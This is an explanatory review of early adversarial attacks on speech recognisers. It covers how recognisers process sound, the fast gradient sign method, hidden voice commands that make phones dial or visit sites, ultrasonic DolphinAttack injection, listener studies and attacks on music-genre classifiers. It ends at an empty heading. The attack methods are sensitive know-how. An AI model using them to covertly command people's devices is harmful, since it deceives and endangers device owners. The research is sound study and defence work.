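# Early Adversarial Experiments on Speech Recognition: Small Noise That People Ignore and Machines Mishear

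## Before 2015: how a recogniser turns sound into text, and how small noise is measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text using a computer program called a speech recogniser. Most people have used one to dictate a message, talk to a phone or read automatic captions. An audio adversarial example is a recording that an attacker has deliberately altered so that a recogniser writes down the wrong words but a listener notices no relevant change. The small signal the attacker adds is called the perturbation.

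Between 2015 and 2018, a few research groups showed that such recordings exist. They also made hidden voice commands, a related but cruder attack in which people hear noise and a recogniser transcribes an instruction. Much of this work took its central idea from image recognition, where researchers had found a similar weakness in 2013. The attacks exploit particular steps between the microphone and the text, so readers need some knowledge of those steps to follow the experiments.

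### From sound to numbers

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. At 16 kHz, a common rate for microphone speech, it takes 16,000 measurements (samples) a second and stores each one as a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* that capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle. A 16 kHz recording therefore holds frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, which covers most of what matters in speech.

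A five-second clip is therefore a list of 80,000 whole numbers. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) writes this list as a vector *x* and the perturbation as a second list *δ* of the same length. The altered recording is *x* + *δ*, added number by number.

Raw samples describe speech poorly, because two people saying the same vowel produce quite different lists of samples. Most recognisers of the period began by reducing the samples to features. In the textbook method, the program slides a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds, and each position gives one frame. At 16 kHz, a frame holds 400 samples and shares 240 with the next frame.

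For each frame a Fourier transform works out how much energy the sound has at each frequency. The program then pools those energies into bands spaced along the mel scale, a scale of pitch on which equal steps sound equal to listeners. The conversion from a frequency *f* in hertz is

$$\text{mel}(f) = 1127 \ln\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

The lowest 1,000 Hz span about 1,000 mels, and the 7,000 Hz above them span only about 1,840. The bands are narrow at low frequencies, where vowels differ, and wide at high frequencies. The recogniser then takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, because the ear responds to ratios of loudness more than to absolute differences.

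The last step takes the spectrum of this logged spectrum, as if it were a sound wave. Broad humps in the logged spectrum come from the shape of the throat and mouth, which determines the vowel. Fine ripples come from the vibration of the vocal folds, which sets the pitch. Keeping only the first 12 values of the result retains the humps and drops the ripples. The recipe then adds the frame's energy, the rates of change of these 13 values, and the rates of change of those rates, making 39 values called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs.

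Each 10-millisecond step brings in 160 new samples and yields 13 new numbers. The other 26 numbers in each frame are differences between neighbouring frames. A great many different waveforms must therefore produce nearly the same MFCCs, and some of those waveforms will sound completely different to a person. The recogniser cannot use anything the feature step discards, though a listener may hear it.

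### Two ways to build a recogniser

For decades the standard way to get from features to words was the hidden Markov model. Gales and Young (2007), in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, could state that almost every large-vocabulary recogniser of the day rested on it. The model describes speech as a chain of states, each standing for a piece of a speech sound, such as the middle of the "a" in "cat". At every frame the chain either stays where it is or moves on, with some probability, and the current state produces a feature vector, also with some probability. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the features. For features *x* and a path of states *a*, the probability of the whole recording is

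$$p(x) = \sum_{a} \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid a_t)\, p(a_t \mid a_{t-1})$$

Recognisers usually computed *p*(*x*ₜ | *a*ₜ) with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves fitted to training data. The mixture gives a high value to MFCC vectors typical of the state *a*ₜ. Recognisers also had a pronunciation dictionary to turn words into speech sounds, a language model to score how likely word sequences are, and a search program to find the best sentence overall. Engineers built and tuned these parts more or less separately. According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), hybrid systems that replaced the Gaussians with a deep neural network had overtaken the older kind by 2012, but they kept the rest of the pipeline.

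In December 2014 a group at the Chinese company Baidu replaced nearly all of the conventional recogniser with one network. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) describes a five-layer network that takes in a spectrogram (the energy at each frequency, frame by frame) and outputs, for every time step, a probability for each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank". The fourth layer passes information along the recording in both directions, so the output at one moment can depend on sound much earlier or later. The network uses no pronunciation dictionary and no predefined set of speech sounds.

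The group trained the network end to end, adjusting every parameter together in one procedure. The procedure scores the network's output against the correct transcript, computes the gradient of that score (how much the score would change for a tiny increase in each parameter), moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this over thousands of hours of speech. Deep Speech got 16.0% of words wrong on a hard set of telephone conversations, the best published result at the time. On the group's own noisy recordings it got 19.1% wrong, compared with 30.5% for the best commercial system they tried. Mixing noise from public video clips into the training speech helped.

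Deep Speech handled noise unusually well for a 2014 system, but nobody had designed that noise to fool it. In end-to-end training, the calculation that shows how to change the parameters can also run one stage further back and show how to change the sound. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 experiments used Mozilla's open version of the same design, which computes MFCCs first and gives 50 outputs per second.

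### Scoring a text without knowing where the letters fall

Speech training data consists of recordings and transcripts, with no labels showing which frame holds which letter. People speak at different speeds, so no fixed rule can match frames to letters. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced CTC, the solution that Deep Speech uses.

The network assigns one symbol to every frame, and a simple rule turns these symbols into text by merging each run of the same symbol into one, then deleting the blanks. The sequence "a a b blank blank b" becomes "a b blank b" and then "abb". Double letters would be impossible without the blank, because the frames d, i, n, n, n, e, r would always shrink to "diner". A blank between two n's keeps them separate, which gives "dinner".

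An alignment of a text is a frame-by-frame sequence of symbols that shrinks to that text. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, one from each frame. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all its alignments. Suppose a recording has two frames, the alphabet has only "a" and the blank, and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second.

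| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | a |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | a |
| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | a |
| blank | blank | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | (empty) |

The text "a" has probability 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.8, and the empty text has probability 0.2. The text "aa" has probability 0 because it would need a blank between the two letters, which requires a third frame.

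The CTC loss, which training minimises, is the negative logarithm of the correct text's probability. Here it is about 0.22 if the right answer is "a" and about 1.61 if the right answer is silence. Real recordings have too many alignments to list. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, gives a count of around 10⁴⁰ for 50 letters spread over 100 frames. The loss can still be computed quickly because two partial alignments that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame can share one running total from there on.

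The trained recogniser still has to pick a text, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame and shrinks the result. This is quick but can miss the most probable text. If "a" had a probability of 0.4 in both frames of the toy example, greedy decoding would choose two blanks, an alignment with a probability of 0.36, and output nothing. The text "a" would have a higher total probability, 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64, split across three alignments.

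Beam search avoids much of this. It moves through the frames with a list of the most promising beginnings of a text, adds together the alignments that lead to the same beginning, and drops the weakest at every step. It can also add in a score from a language model. The Deep Speech group kept between 1,000 and 8,000 candidates at a time and looked for the text *c* with the highest value of

$$\log P(c \mid x) + \alpha \log P_{\text{lm}}(c) + \beta \cdot \text{word count}(c)$$

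where *P*ₗₘ is the language model's probability and the group tuned the weights *α* and *β* on separate data. The network alone produced "what is the weather like in bostin right now", and the language model corrected the city. Since the two decoders can give different texts for the same sound, an attack has to name the decoder it works against.

### Counting errors and measuring loudness

Word error rate is the standard score for a recogniser. It is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the correct text into the recogniser's output, divided by the number of words in the correct text. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a telephone call in which someone said "i um the phone is i left the portable phone upstairs last night". The recogniser output "form of stores" for "phone upstairs". Over the whole sentence it made six substitutions, three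 insertions and one deletion against 13 correct words, a rate of 10/13 or 76.9%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

Word error rate depends heavily on how hard the recording is to recognise, even without an attack. Systems from 2023 and 2024 got about 1.4% of words wrong on clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The error rate under attack therefore means little without the rate on the same unaltered recordings. Researchers often use a stricter test for attacks meant to produce a particular sentence. Carlini and Wagner count a success only when the output matches the chosen text exactly.

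For the size of the perturbation the later sections mostly use relative loudness in decibels (dB), as Carlini and Wagner define it. Take the largest sample in each signal, ignoring its sign, and compare the two on a logarithmic scale:

$$dB(x) = \max_i\, 20 \log_{10} |x_i|, \qquad dB_x(\delta) = dB(\delta) - dB(x)$$

The result is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording, and a more negative result means a quieter perturbation. The ratio of the perturbation's peak to the recording's peak is 10 raised to the power of the decibel figure divided by 20. Every 20 dB changes this ratio by a factor of ten, and every 6 dB by a factor of about two. At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is 10% of the recording's, at −31 dB about 2.8%, and at −38 dB about 1.3%. In a recording whose loudest sample is 20,000, those perturbations would peak at roughly 2,000, 560 and 250.

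A difference of 31 dB is roughly the gap between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. Noise that far below speech is faint but may still be audible. The measure depends only on the peak of each signal, so a hiss at −31 dB gets the same score whether it lies beneath a loud vowel, which may cover it, or continues through a pause, where a listener can hear it. Carlini and Wagner concede that the measure may be imperfect but argue that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible anyway. Readers can also listen to the recordings and judge for themselves.

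### What image researchers had found

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make image classifiers fail with changes too small to see. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. Until then, people had reasonably assumed that a network that labels a picture correctly would also correctly label anything that looks identical to it.

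They searched for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that would make the network give *x* + *r* a chosen wrong label *l*, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label *l*, and looked for the smallest weight on size that still gave a successful attack. With this method, they made AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, label one picture after another as an "ostrich".

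"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" compared crafted changes with random noise on small images of handwritten digits. Crafted changes with a typical size of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. This result is relevant to sound because the damage depended far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

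The examples also carried over between networks, an effect later called transfer. Images crafted against one small digit-recognition network fooled a second, slightly different one 20.3% of the time, and images crafted against the second fooled the first 6.6% of the time. Somewhat larger random noise never fooled either network.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. A single unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input changes by the same tiny amount *ε*, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, each change increases the sum. The total effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only *ε*. If every weight has size 0.5 and *ε* is 0.01, then 100 inputs shift the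 sum by 0.5 and 100,000 inputs shift it by 500. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with 100,000 inputs would typically shift the sum by less than 2.

Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums near any given input for the reasoning to hold. That gave them a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

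Here *J* is the loss used in training, *θ* the network's parameters and *y* the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows how the loss would change with a small increase in each pixel. The sign function keeps only whether each value is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by exactly *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. In the paper's famous example, *ε* is 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the network labels a panda a "gibbon".

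On handwritten digits, with *ε* at 0.25, the method made one strong network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, though people can still read the digits. Training the network on such examples cut its error on them to 17.9%. Training it on images with random noise of the same size barely helped, and the error was still 86.2%.

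To aim for a particular wrong label *t*, the attacker computes the loss for *t* and steps the opposite way, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out side by side with the original:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \epsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\right)$$

Taking one step is quick, but it seldom finds the smallest change that would work. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the inventors of the one-step method designed it for speed. It works better to take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping the total change within *ε*.

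### The vocabulary of attacks

An untargeted attack causes any error at all. A targeted attack produces an output that the attacker chose beforehand. The difference is larger for speech than for images, because even a trivial slip in a transcript counts as an error. Zhang's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (The Gradient, 2018) gives the example of "I'm taking a walk in Central Park" coming out as "I am taking a walk in Central Park", which would harm nobody. A targeted attack might turn the same recording into a call to the emergency services, or into silence. An untargeted attack can still matter if it ruins the whole transcript, so the word error rate is the most informative measure for untargeted attacks.

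In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. One black-box method is to craft examples on a model the attacker does control and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target model.

The last distinction is how the audio reaches the recogniser. With direct input, the attacker feeds the altered file straight to the recogniser, so every sample arrives unchanged. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the file and a microphone picks it up. The loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies better than others, the room adds echoes, and the microphone adds noise. These distortions may stop a perturbation made of tiny, exactly chosen changes from working.

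### Why sound looked harder

Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic implied that recordings should be easy to attack, because five seconds of sound contain 80,000 inputs to adjust. Two features of speech recognisers made people less sure.

One obstacle was the feature step. An attacker can directly change the pixels that an image classifier takes as input, but a recogniser built on MFCCs takes features computed from a waveform, and the attacker has to deliver the waveform. Even after working out which features would fool the network, the attacker must find a sound that produces them. This is awkward because the frames overlap, so changing a sample to suit one frame also changes its neighbours. The alternative is to carry the gradient back through the logarithms, mel bands and Fourier transform to the samples. Researchers had found that difficult in practice, and the extra non-linearity gave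 some reason to doubt that a single straight step would work.

The output also made speech recognisers harder to attack than image classifiers. An image classifier has one probability for "gibbon", and the attacker raises it. A recogniser has a probability for each symbol in each frame, and a separate decoder then picks the text. With 29 symbols, ten frames already allow more than 400 trillion sequences. Because the decoder outputs only the text it picks, a small change in the sound usually leaves that text unchanged and gives the attacker no sign of progress. The CTC loss could get round this, because it is a single smooth number that measures how far the network's output is from any given text. But it was a tool for training, and it was an open question whether it could also steer a recording towards a false sentence without people noticing the change. Cisse and colleagues, who had attacked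 speech recognisers themselves, wrote in 2017 that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" on these systems than on vision systems. Carlini and Wagner quote that remark at the start of their January 2018 paper, in which they altered recordings so that a recogniser transcribed them as any sentence they chose.

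## 2015 to 2017: commands that devices obey and people hear as noise

The earliest attacks on speech recognisers used sounds that people could hear but not understand. A hidden voice command is often as loud as speech, but a person takes it for static or electronic chatter. Relative loudness, the measure used for small perturbations, is not useful for these attacks because the listener has no original recording to compare the command with. Researchers instead judge an attack by how much more often a machine gets the command right than a person does.

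### Mangled speech

Four researchers at Georgetown University made the first such commands in 2015. *Cocaine Noodles*, by Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, is named after a mistake that phone owners had noticed. Google Now, then the voice assistant on Android phones, often mistook the spoken words "cocaine noodles" for its wake phrase, "OK Google". The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could cause such mistakes on purpose, with sounds that people would not recognise as speech.

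In their example, a lift's loudspeaker plays an odd noise that makes a phone in a passenger's pocket text a premium-rate number. The same noise could reach millions of phones through a radio programme or a popular video. The group used sounds that people can hear, because recognisers usually discard anything that is too weak or lies outside the frequencies of speech. They argued that even quiet offices produce unexplained electronic noises and that people almost always ignore them.

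The attack starts with an ordinary recording of the command. A program computes the recording's MFCCs with coarser settings than usual, so they keep less detail, then builds a new waveform that has those coefficients and fills in the missing detail with noise. The result keeps roughly the information that a recogniser extracts and loses much of what a person relies on. If the settings are too coarse, the machine fails as well, and if they are too fine, people can follow the words. The group searched by hand for settings between these extremes, checking candidates against Google's public speech service.

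The researchers made five commands: "OK Google", "open xkcd.com", "show facebook.com", and instructions to call one number and text "how are you doing" to another. Two of the researchers each listened to about 500 candidate clips and picked out 105. Paid listeners then helped narrow the list, and the researchers favored the clips these listeners found hardest to understand. They played the chosen clips through loudspeakers about 30 cm from a Samsung Galaxy S4 running Google Now, in a fairly quiet room. All of the clips triggered the intended action, as the unaltered recordings had.

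The group hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to transcribe the clips, and offered a bonus for each correct answer. They scored each answer by its phoneme edit distance, which is the number of speech sounds one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the answer into the command, divided by the number of speech sounds in the command. A perfect answer scores 0 and a blank one scores 1. More than 95% of listeners transcribed the normal recording of "OK Google" exactly, and its median score was 0. The mangled version had a median score of 1. Workers heard it as phrases such as "cookie coo coo" and "Hoo Hee Hoo Haw", although one came close with "Open Google".

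The gap was smaller for the commands to make a call and to send a text, which were longer and gave listeners more context to guess from. More people worked out "facebook.com" than "xkcd.com", probably because more people know the site. The group kept the clips that were hardest to understand out of several hundred candidates, as a real attacker would, so the scores are a fair guide to the threat but not to how a typical mangled clip sounds. The phone test was also done under easy conditions, with a single model of phone at arm's length in a quiet room.

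### Two phones in a noisy room

The following year all four Georgetown researchers worked with a group at the University of California, Berkeley, to try the method under harder conditions. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), treated the recogniser as a black box and used the same mangling program. They played the commands from loudspeakers about three metres from an iPhone 6 and a Galaxy S4, both using Google's newly updated recogniser. They also played recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause through speakers in the ceiling. The commands reached the phones about 15 dB above this background.

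The researchers tested three commands. They ran 40 trials of each version on the phones and collected 260 to 456 transcriptions of each version from Mechanical Turk workers. Four of the researchers judged whether each worker's answer meant the same as the command, without knowing which version the worker had heard. For example, "activate airplane functionality" would count as understanding "turn on airplane mode".

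| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, obfuscated | People, normal | People, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

The overall figures combine three quite different results. With "OK Google", the attack worked as intended, cutting people's understanding to a quarter of its former level without making the phones do worse. With "turn on airplane mode", both people and phones did worse. With "call 911", the effect was the opposite of the one intended, as obfuscation more than halved the phones' success and people understood the obfuscated version slightly better than the normal one. Without that command, people understood only 24% of the obfuscated clips, and the phones recognized 70%.

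Carlini and colleagues attributed the "call 911" result to priming, in which knowing what to expect makes speech easier to hear. An attacker who tunes a clip by ear already knows the words, so they can't easily judge how clear the clip is to anyone else. The researchers had thought their "call 911" clip was unintelligible, but 246 of 260 transcriptions were correct. Their own priming is an odd explanation for this, because knowing the words should have made the clip seem clearer to them than it was. Their second suggestion fits better. The workers were all Americans, who have heard "call 911" many times, and they may have needed only a trace of it to fill in the rest. The researchers noted that an attacker could avoid the problem by testing clips on several rounds of strangers.

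Listeners' success rate on the obfuscated "turn on airplane mode" rose from 24% to 47% when the researchers counted anyone who got at least half of the speech sounds right. Many people had evidently caught part of the phrase without grasping its meaning. The attack also failed beyond 3.5 metres, or when the command was less than 5 dB louder than the background, because the phones could not identify any speech.

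### Building a command from the recogniser's own parameters

Carlini and colleagues then tried a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an older type of open-source recogniser that uses a hidden Markov model and Gaussian mixtures. The attacker can read the centre and spread of every Gaussian in the model, and the dictionary that splits words into phonemes, the individual speech sounds.

Their first version chose a target set of MFCCs and used gradient descent, the same step-by-step search that trains a network, to find a sound with those values. This meant dealing with overlapping frames. In Sphinx each frame holds 410 samples and shares 250 of them with the frame before. The program therefore left the shared samples, *s*, as they were and searched only for the 160 new ones, *x*, that minimise

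$$\left\| \text{MFCC}(s, x) - t \right\|^2$$

where *t* holds the 13 target values for the frame. With 160 numbers to adjust and 13 to match, the search usually came close enough. But people could understand these clips as well as the mangled ones, presumably because features copied from real speech bring much of its clarity with them.

Two changes accounted for the improvement. First, the program stopped copying any particular recording. Sphinx divides each phoneme into a beginning, a middle and an end state, and each state accepts a range of features described by eight bell curves. The program worked out the sequence of states for the command and tried all eight curves for each state to find the one with the best score. Each frame's features include rates of change that depend on neighbouring frames, so the program had to plan a few frames ahead. It then generated one frame of sound, measured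 that frame's actual features, and planned again from there.

The second change was to speed up the speech. A phoneme normally lasts perhaps a dozen frames, and the attack tried to use four. A hidden Markov model can stay in a state for one frame or many with little effect on the score, so Sphinx still recognises a phoneme shortened to about 40 milliseconds. People are much more sensitive to timing and struggle to follow speech this fast. After the group gave more frames to the words that needed them, Sphinx recognised over 90% of the generated phrases when it received the files directly.

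When the group played the files through a loudspeaker, Sphinx could not transcribe them. The search had produced spikes in the waveform too sharp for a loudspeaker membrane to reproduce, so the researchers added a penalty for abrupt changes. They also fitted a model to predict how the MFCCs would change between the file and the microphone. Neither step was enough, but the features before and after playing were closely correlated (0.97), which suggested a simple correction. The program played each frame through the loudspeaker, recorded it, and shifted its target by the difference between the recorded features and the intended ones. It did this 50 times per frame and kept the best attempt.

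The command "okay google, take a picture" took 32 hours to make in this way and was 101 frames long, or about one second of sound. Sphinx recognised it 82 of the 100 times it was played. The test used one loudspeaker, half a metre from the microphone, in a room with almost no background noise, and the correction was specific to that loudspeaker. The attacker can replay the finished file on the same loudspeaker indefinitely, which makes the long computation less of an obstacle.

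The researchers judged that only 1 of 377 listener transcriptions of the obfuscated commands captured the meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for a person speaking normally. Three quarters of the answers had no word in common with the real phrase, and 37 of the 377 (10%) passed the measure that requires half of the speech sounds. In a second study, the group placed an obfuscated phrase between two normal ones and asked people to transcribe what they heard. Only 24% wrote anything for the middle part, and the researchers concluded that most listeners did not take it for speech.

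The mangled clips that carry hidden commands contain barely enough information for a recogniser, so a slight loss of quality makes them harder to recognise than normal speech with the same loss. When the researchers deleted a random 8% of the samples from each recording, the share of mangled sentences that Google's service transcribed correctly fell from 42% to 27%, while accuracy on normal speech dropped by about 1%. Deleting 20% cut the mangled share to 7% but reduced accuracy on normal speech by 14%, probably too much for anyone who depends on voice control. A simple classifier trained to tell mangled clips from human speech caught 99.8% of them. It also caught 69% of a set of white-box commands, a kind it had not been trained on, while wrongly flagging under 1% of recordings of people with various accents. The researchers did not promise that these defences would work against an attacker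 who knew about them.

### Attacks on the stages before the model

The two Georgetown attacks worked because of the feature step, as later research showed more clearly. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) criticised earlier hidden commands for often depending on knowledge of one model and on particular loudspeakers and microphones. They looked for noisy versions of a recording that give nearly the same features as the original, without using any information about the model. They produced more than 20,000 such clips, each within seconds, and succeeded against all 12 systems they tried, seven of them commercial. They argued that a better model would help little, because the features it receives during an attack are almost identical to those of normal speech. The argument is strong for recognisers that rely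 on fixed features such as MFCCs, as nearly all did at the time.

In August 2017, two groups attacked the microphone instead of the recogniser. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, and Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, noted that people still notice hidden commands as noise, so they sent their commands as ultrasound, above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing. A microphone should not pick up ultrasound, but its output is not exactly proportional to the sound pressure, and this distortion creates new frequencies equal to the differences between those in the incoming sound. These new frequencies can form an ordinary spoken command, which the recogniser processes like any other. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models running seven recognition systems, and every device accepted a wake phrase, a command or both, at distances from 2 cm to 1.75 metres.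 Song and Mittal succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts on an Android phone three metres away and in 40 of 50 on an Amazon Echo at two metres. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) gives a range of up to 7.6 metres for a later attack with an array of ultrasonic speakers. In all these attacks, the recogniser correctly transcribes the speech it receives from the microphone. The flaw is in the hardware, and a microphone that suppressed ultrasound would remove it.

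### What people can make out

Unlike ultrasound, the commands made for Sphinx are audible to people, and the claim that people hear no speech in them rests mainly on transcription tests. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, considered transcription a poor test. Someone may recognise a sound as speech, or catch one word of it, and still be unable to write the sentence down. Partial knowledge can matter in practice, because a phone owner who realises that something is giving the phone orders can check it without knowing what the order was.

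The two psychologists made new commands with Carlini and colleagues' code for Sphinx, leaving out the correction for loudspeakers to make the clips as hard as possible to understand. They first confirmed the earlier result. People who could play each clip only once transcribed 0.6% of the commands correctly, compared with 97% for clean synthetic speech. A separate group who could replay the clips as often as they liked transcribed none correctly.

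They then ran five experiments, each with 100 new participants recruited online, and fixed the designs and analyses in advance. On average, 77% of participants passed the checks on attention and sound quality. Every question had two possible answers, so guesses would be right 50% of the time.

The first experiment used 54 familiar phrases, such as "laughter is the best medicine". Participants heard each command forwards and backwards, in random order, and chose the version that contained English. A reversed clip has the same length, loudness and mix of frequencies as the original, which rules out many simple cues. Participants chose correctly 70.6% of the time, and 93% of them were right more than half the time. The experimenters repeated the test with the five clips that Carlini and colleagues had put online, and participants chose correctly 68.9% of the time.

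To choose between two clips, a listener only has to judge which one sounds more like speech. In the second experiment, participants heard one clip at a time and said whether it contained speech. Their accuracy fell to 62.2%.

Neither task required participants to understand any words. Natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and reversed sounds do the opposite, so participants might have picked the right clip just from how its loudness changed. The third experiment tested comprehension. The experimenters took the 20 phrases that participants had classified best in the second experiment, cut off the last word, and asked which of two words came next. After "It is no use crying over spilled", the choice might be "milk" or "medicine". Participants were right 67.6% of the time.

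Priming could have affected this result too. A participant who heard only noise might read the word "medicine", think of a proverb that ends with it, replay the clip and then hear the proverb. In the fourth experiment, participants saw the two words only after the clip had finished. Accuracy was 67.8% overall, and 69.8% on trials in which the participant did not replay the clip and so never heard it after seeing the options.

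A single word such as "crying" might be enough to find "milk", so the fifth experiment used arithmetic problems, where every word matters. Participants heard problems such as "six minus two", chose between two answers, and were right 64.6% of the time. Someone who caught only "minus" could still have done better than chance by picking the smaller number, but accuracy was 67.8% on the trials where that strategy leads to the wrong answer.

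These scores are well above chance but far short of easy understanding. If a listener either knows the answer or guesses blindly, 64.6% correct means knowing it about 29% of the time. Unlike a bystander, the participants knew that a message was there, could usually replay it, and were listening for famous phrases or small numbers. The third and fourth experiments also used only the phrases that had been easiest to recognise as speech. A passenger in a lift, with no reason to expect speech in the noise from the ceiling, would surely do worse.

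Real commands to a phone, however, vary little. Lepori and Firestone point out that an order to dial a number resembles their sums, with a few possible words in a fixed pattern. The 2016 result for "call 911" supports them, since people familiar with the phrase understood it through heavy distortion without prompting. It is therefore too strong to say that people do not hear speech in these commands. The transcription tests establish only that an unprepared listener is very unlikely to identify the command.

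Lepori and Firestone separate "fooling" examples like these, which people hear as noise and machines accept as valid input, from "perturbed" ones, which people hear as ordinary recordings. Carlini and colleagues had already seen perturbed examples as the next step in 2016. Their white-box commands sounded much like white noise, and they left open whether an attack could instead sound like music or another harmless sound, and whether their method would extend to recognisers built from neural networks.

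## 2015 to 2017: the first recordings changed by noise too small to notice

Researchers fooled audio classifiers with faint noise before they fooled speech recognisers. A classifier sorts recordings into a few categories instead of transcribing them, so an attacker only has to raise the probability of a wrong category, as with images. Researchers did this to music classifiers in 2015, the year of the first hidden voice commands. A comparable result for a neural network that transcribes speech came in July 2017.

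### Music in the wrong genre

Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, trained neural networks to name the genre of a piece of music. They used two collections with ten genres each, GTZAN (1,000 excerpts of 30 seconds) and the Latin Music Database (3,229 tracks). Their plain network took in 46 milliseconds of sound at a time. Their convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across a picture of the sound, took in 2.35 seconds. For both networks, they averaged the confidence in each genre over the whole excerpt.

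The networks' input was the strength of each frequency in each frame, not the waveform. Neighbouring frames overlap by half, so most altered spectra match no real sound. The researchers' program dealt with this by repeating three steps:

1. It moved the spectra slightly in the direction that raised the network's confidence in a chosen genre.
2. It turned the result into a sound, taking the timing of each frequency's wave from the original recording, and computed the spectra of that sound.
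3. If the total change had passed a set limit, it shrank the change back towards the original.

The program stopped when the network's average confidence in the chosen genre reached a threshold, usually 90%, or after 100 rounds.

The researchers measured the noise by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the music with the energy of the noise over the whole clip. A higher ratio means quieter noise, unlike relative loudness, which rises as the noise gets louder. At 20 dB, the noise has about a tenth of the amplitude of the music.

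In one test, the program picked a random genre for each excerpt and searched for noise that would make the network output that genre. The noise had to be at least 15 dB quieter than the music. On GTZAN, accuracy fell from 49% to the level of guessing, with noise that averaged 23 dB below the music, or about 7% of its amplitude. The accuracy of the convolutional network, which the group trained on the Latin collection, fell less, from 63% to 41%, with noise about 16 dB below the music.

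In a harsher test on the Latin collection, the group removed the limit on noise and tried to make every answer wrong. They also tested networks whose training had included adversarial examples.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Plain, adversarial training | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
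| Convolutional, adversarial training | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

The plain network's accuracy collapsed under noise about 1.3% of the size of the music. The convolutional network still got a fifth of the answers right under noise about a third of the size of the music. Adversarial training somewhat lowered both networks' accuracy on unaltered music and gave them almost no protection, although it had helped Goodfellow and colleagues with handwritten digits. Kereliuk and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so densely packed among possible inputs that training on a few of them doesn't cover the rest.

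They also took ten songs about horses and made the GTZAN system assign each song to every genre in turn, with one exception. The noise averaged 34.5 dB when they required 50% confidence and 26.8 dB when they required 90%. Noise at 31 dB was enough to make the system label the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses" as hip-hop. The choice of horses refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from people nearby. The researchers suspected that their networks relied on similarly accidental cues. A network that got 81% on GTZAN with a random split of the excerpts got only 49% after they removed duplicates and kept each artist in only one part of the split. The changes that fooled the networks were also mostly in the high frequencies, far from most of what a listener would use to tell jazz from reggae.

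Carlini and Wagner later listed this work among untargeted attacks, although the researchers could make the system label the horse songs as any genre they chose. Kereliuk and colleagues call the noise "certainly perceptible", though very minor, and note that the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and style stay the same. They put the recordings online but ran no formal listening test.

### Judging the speaker

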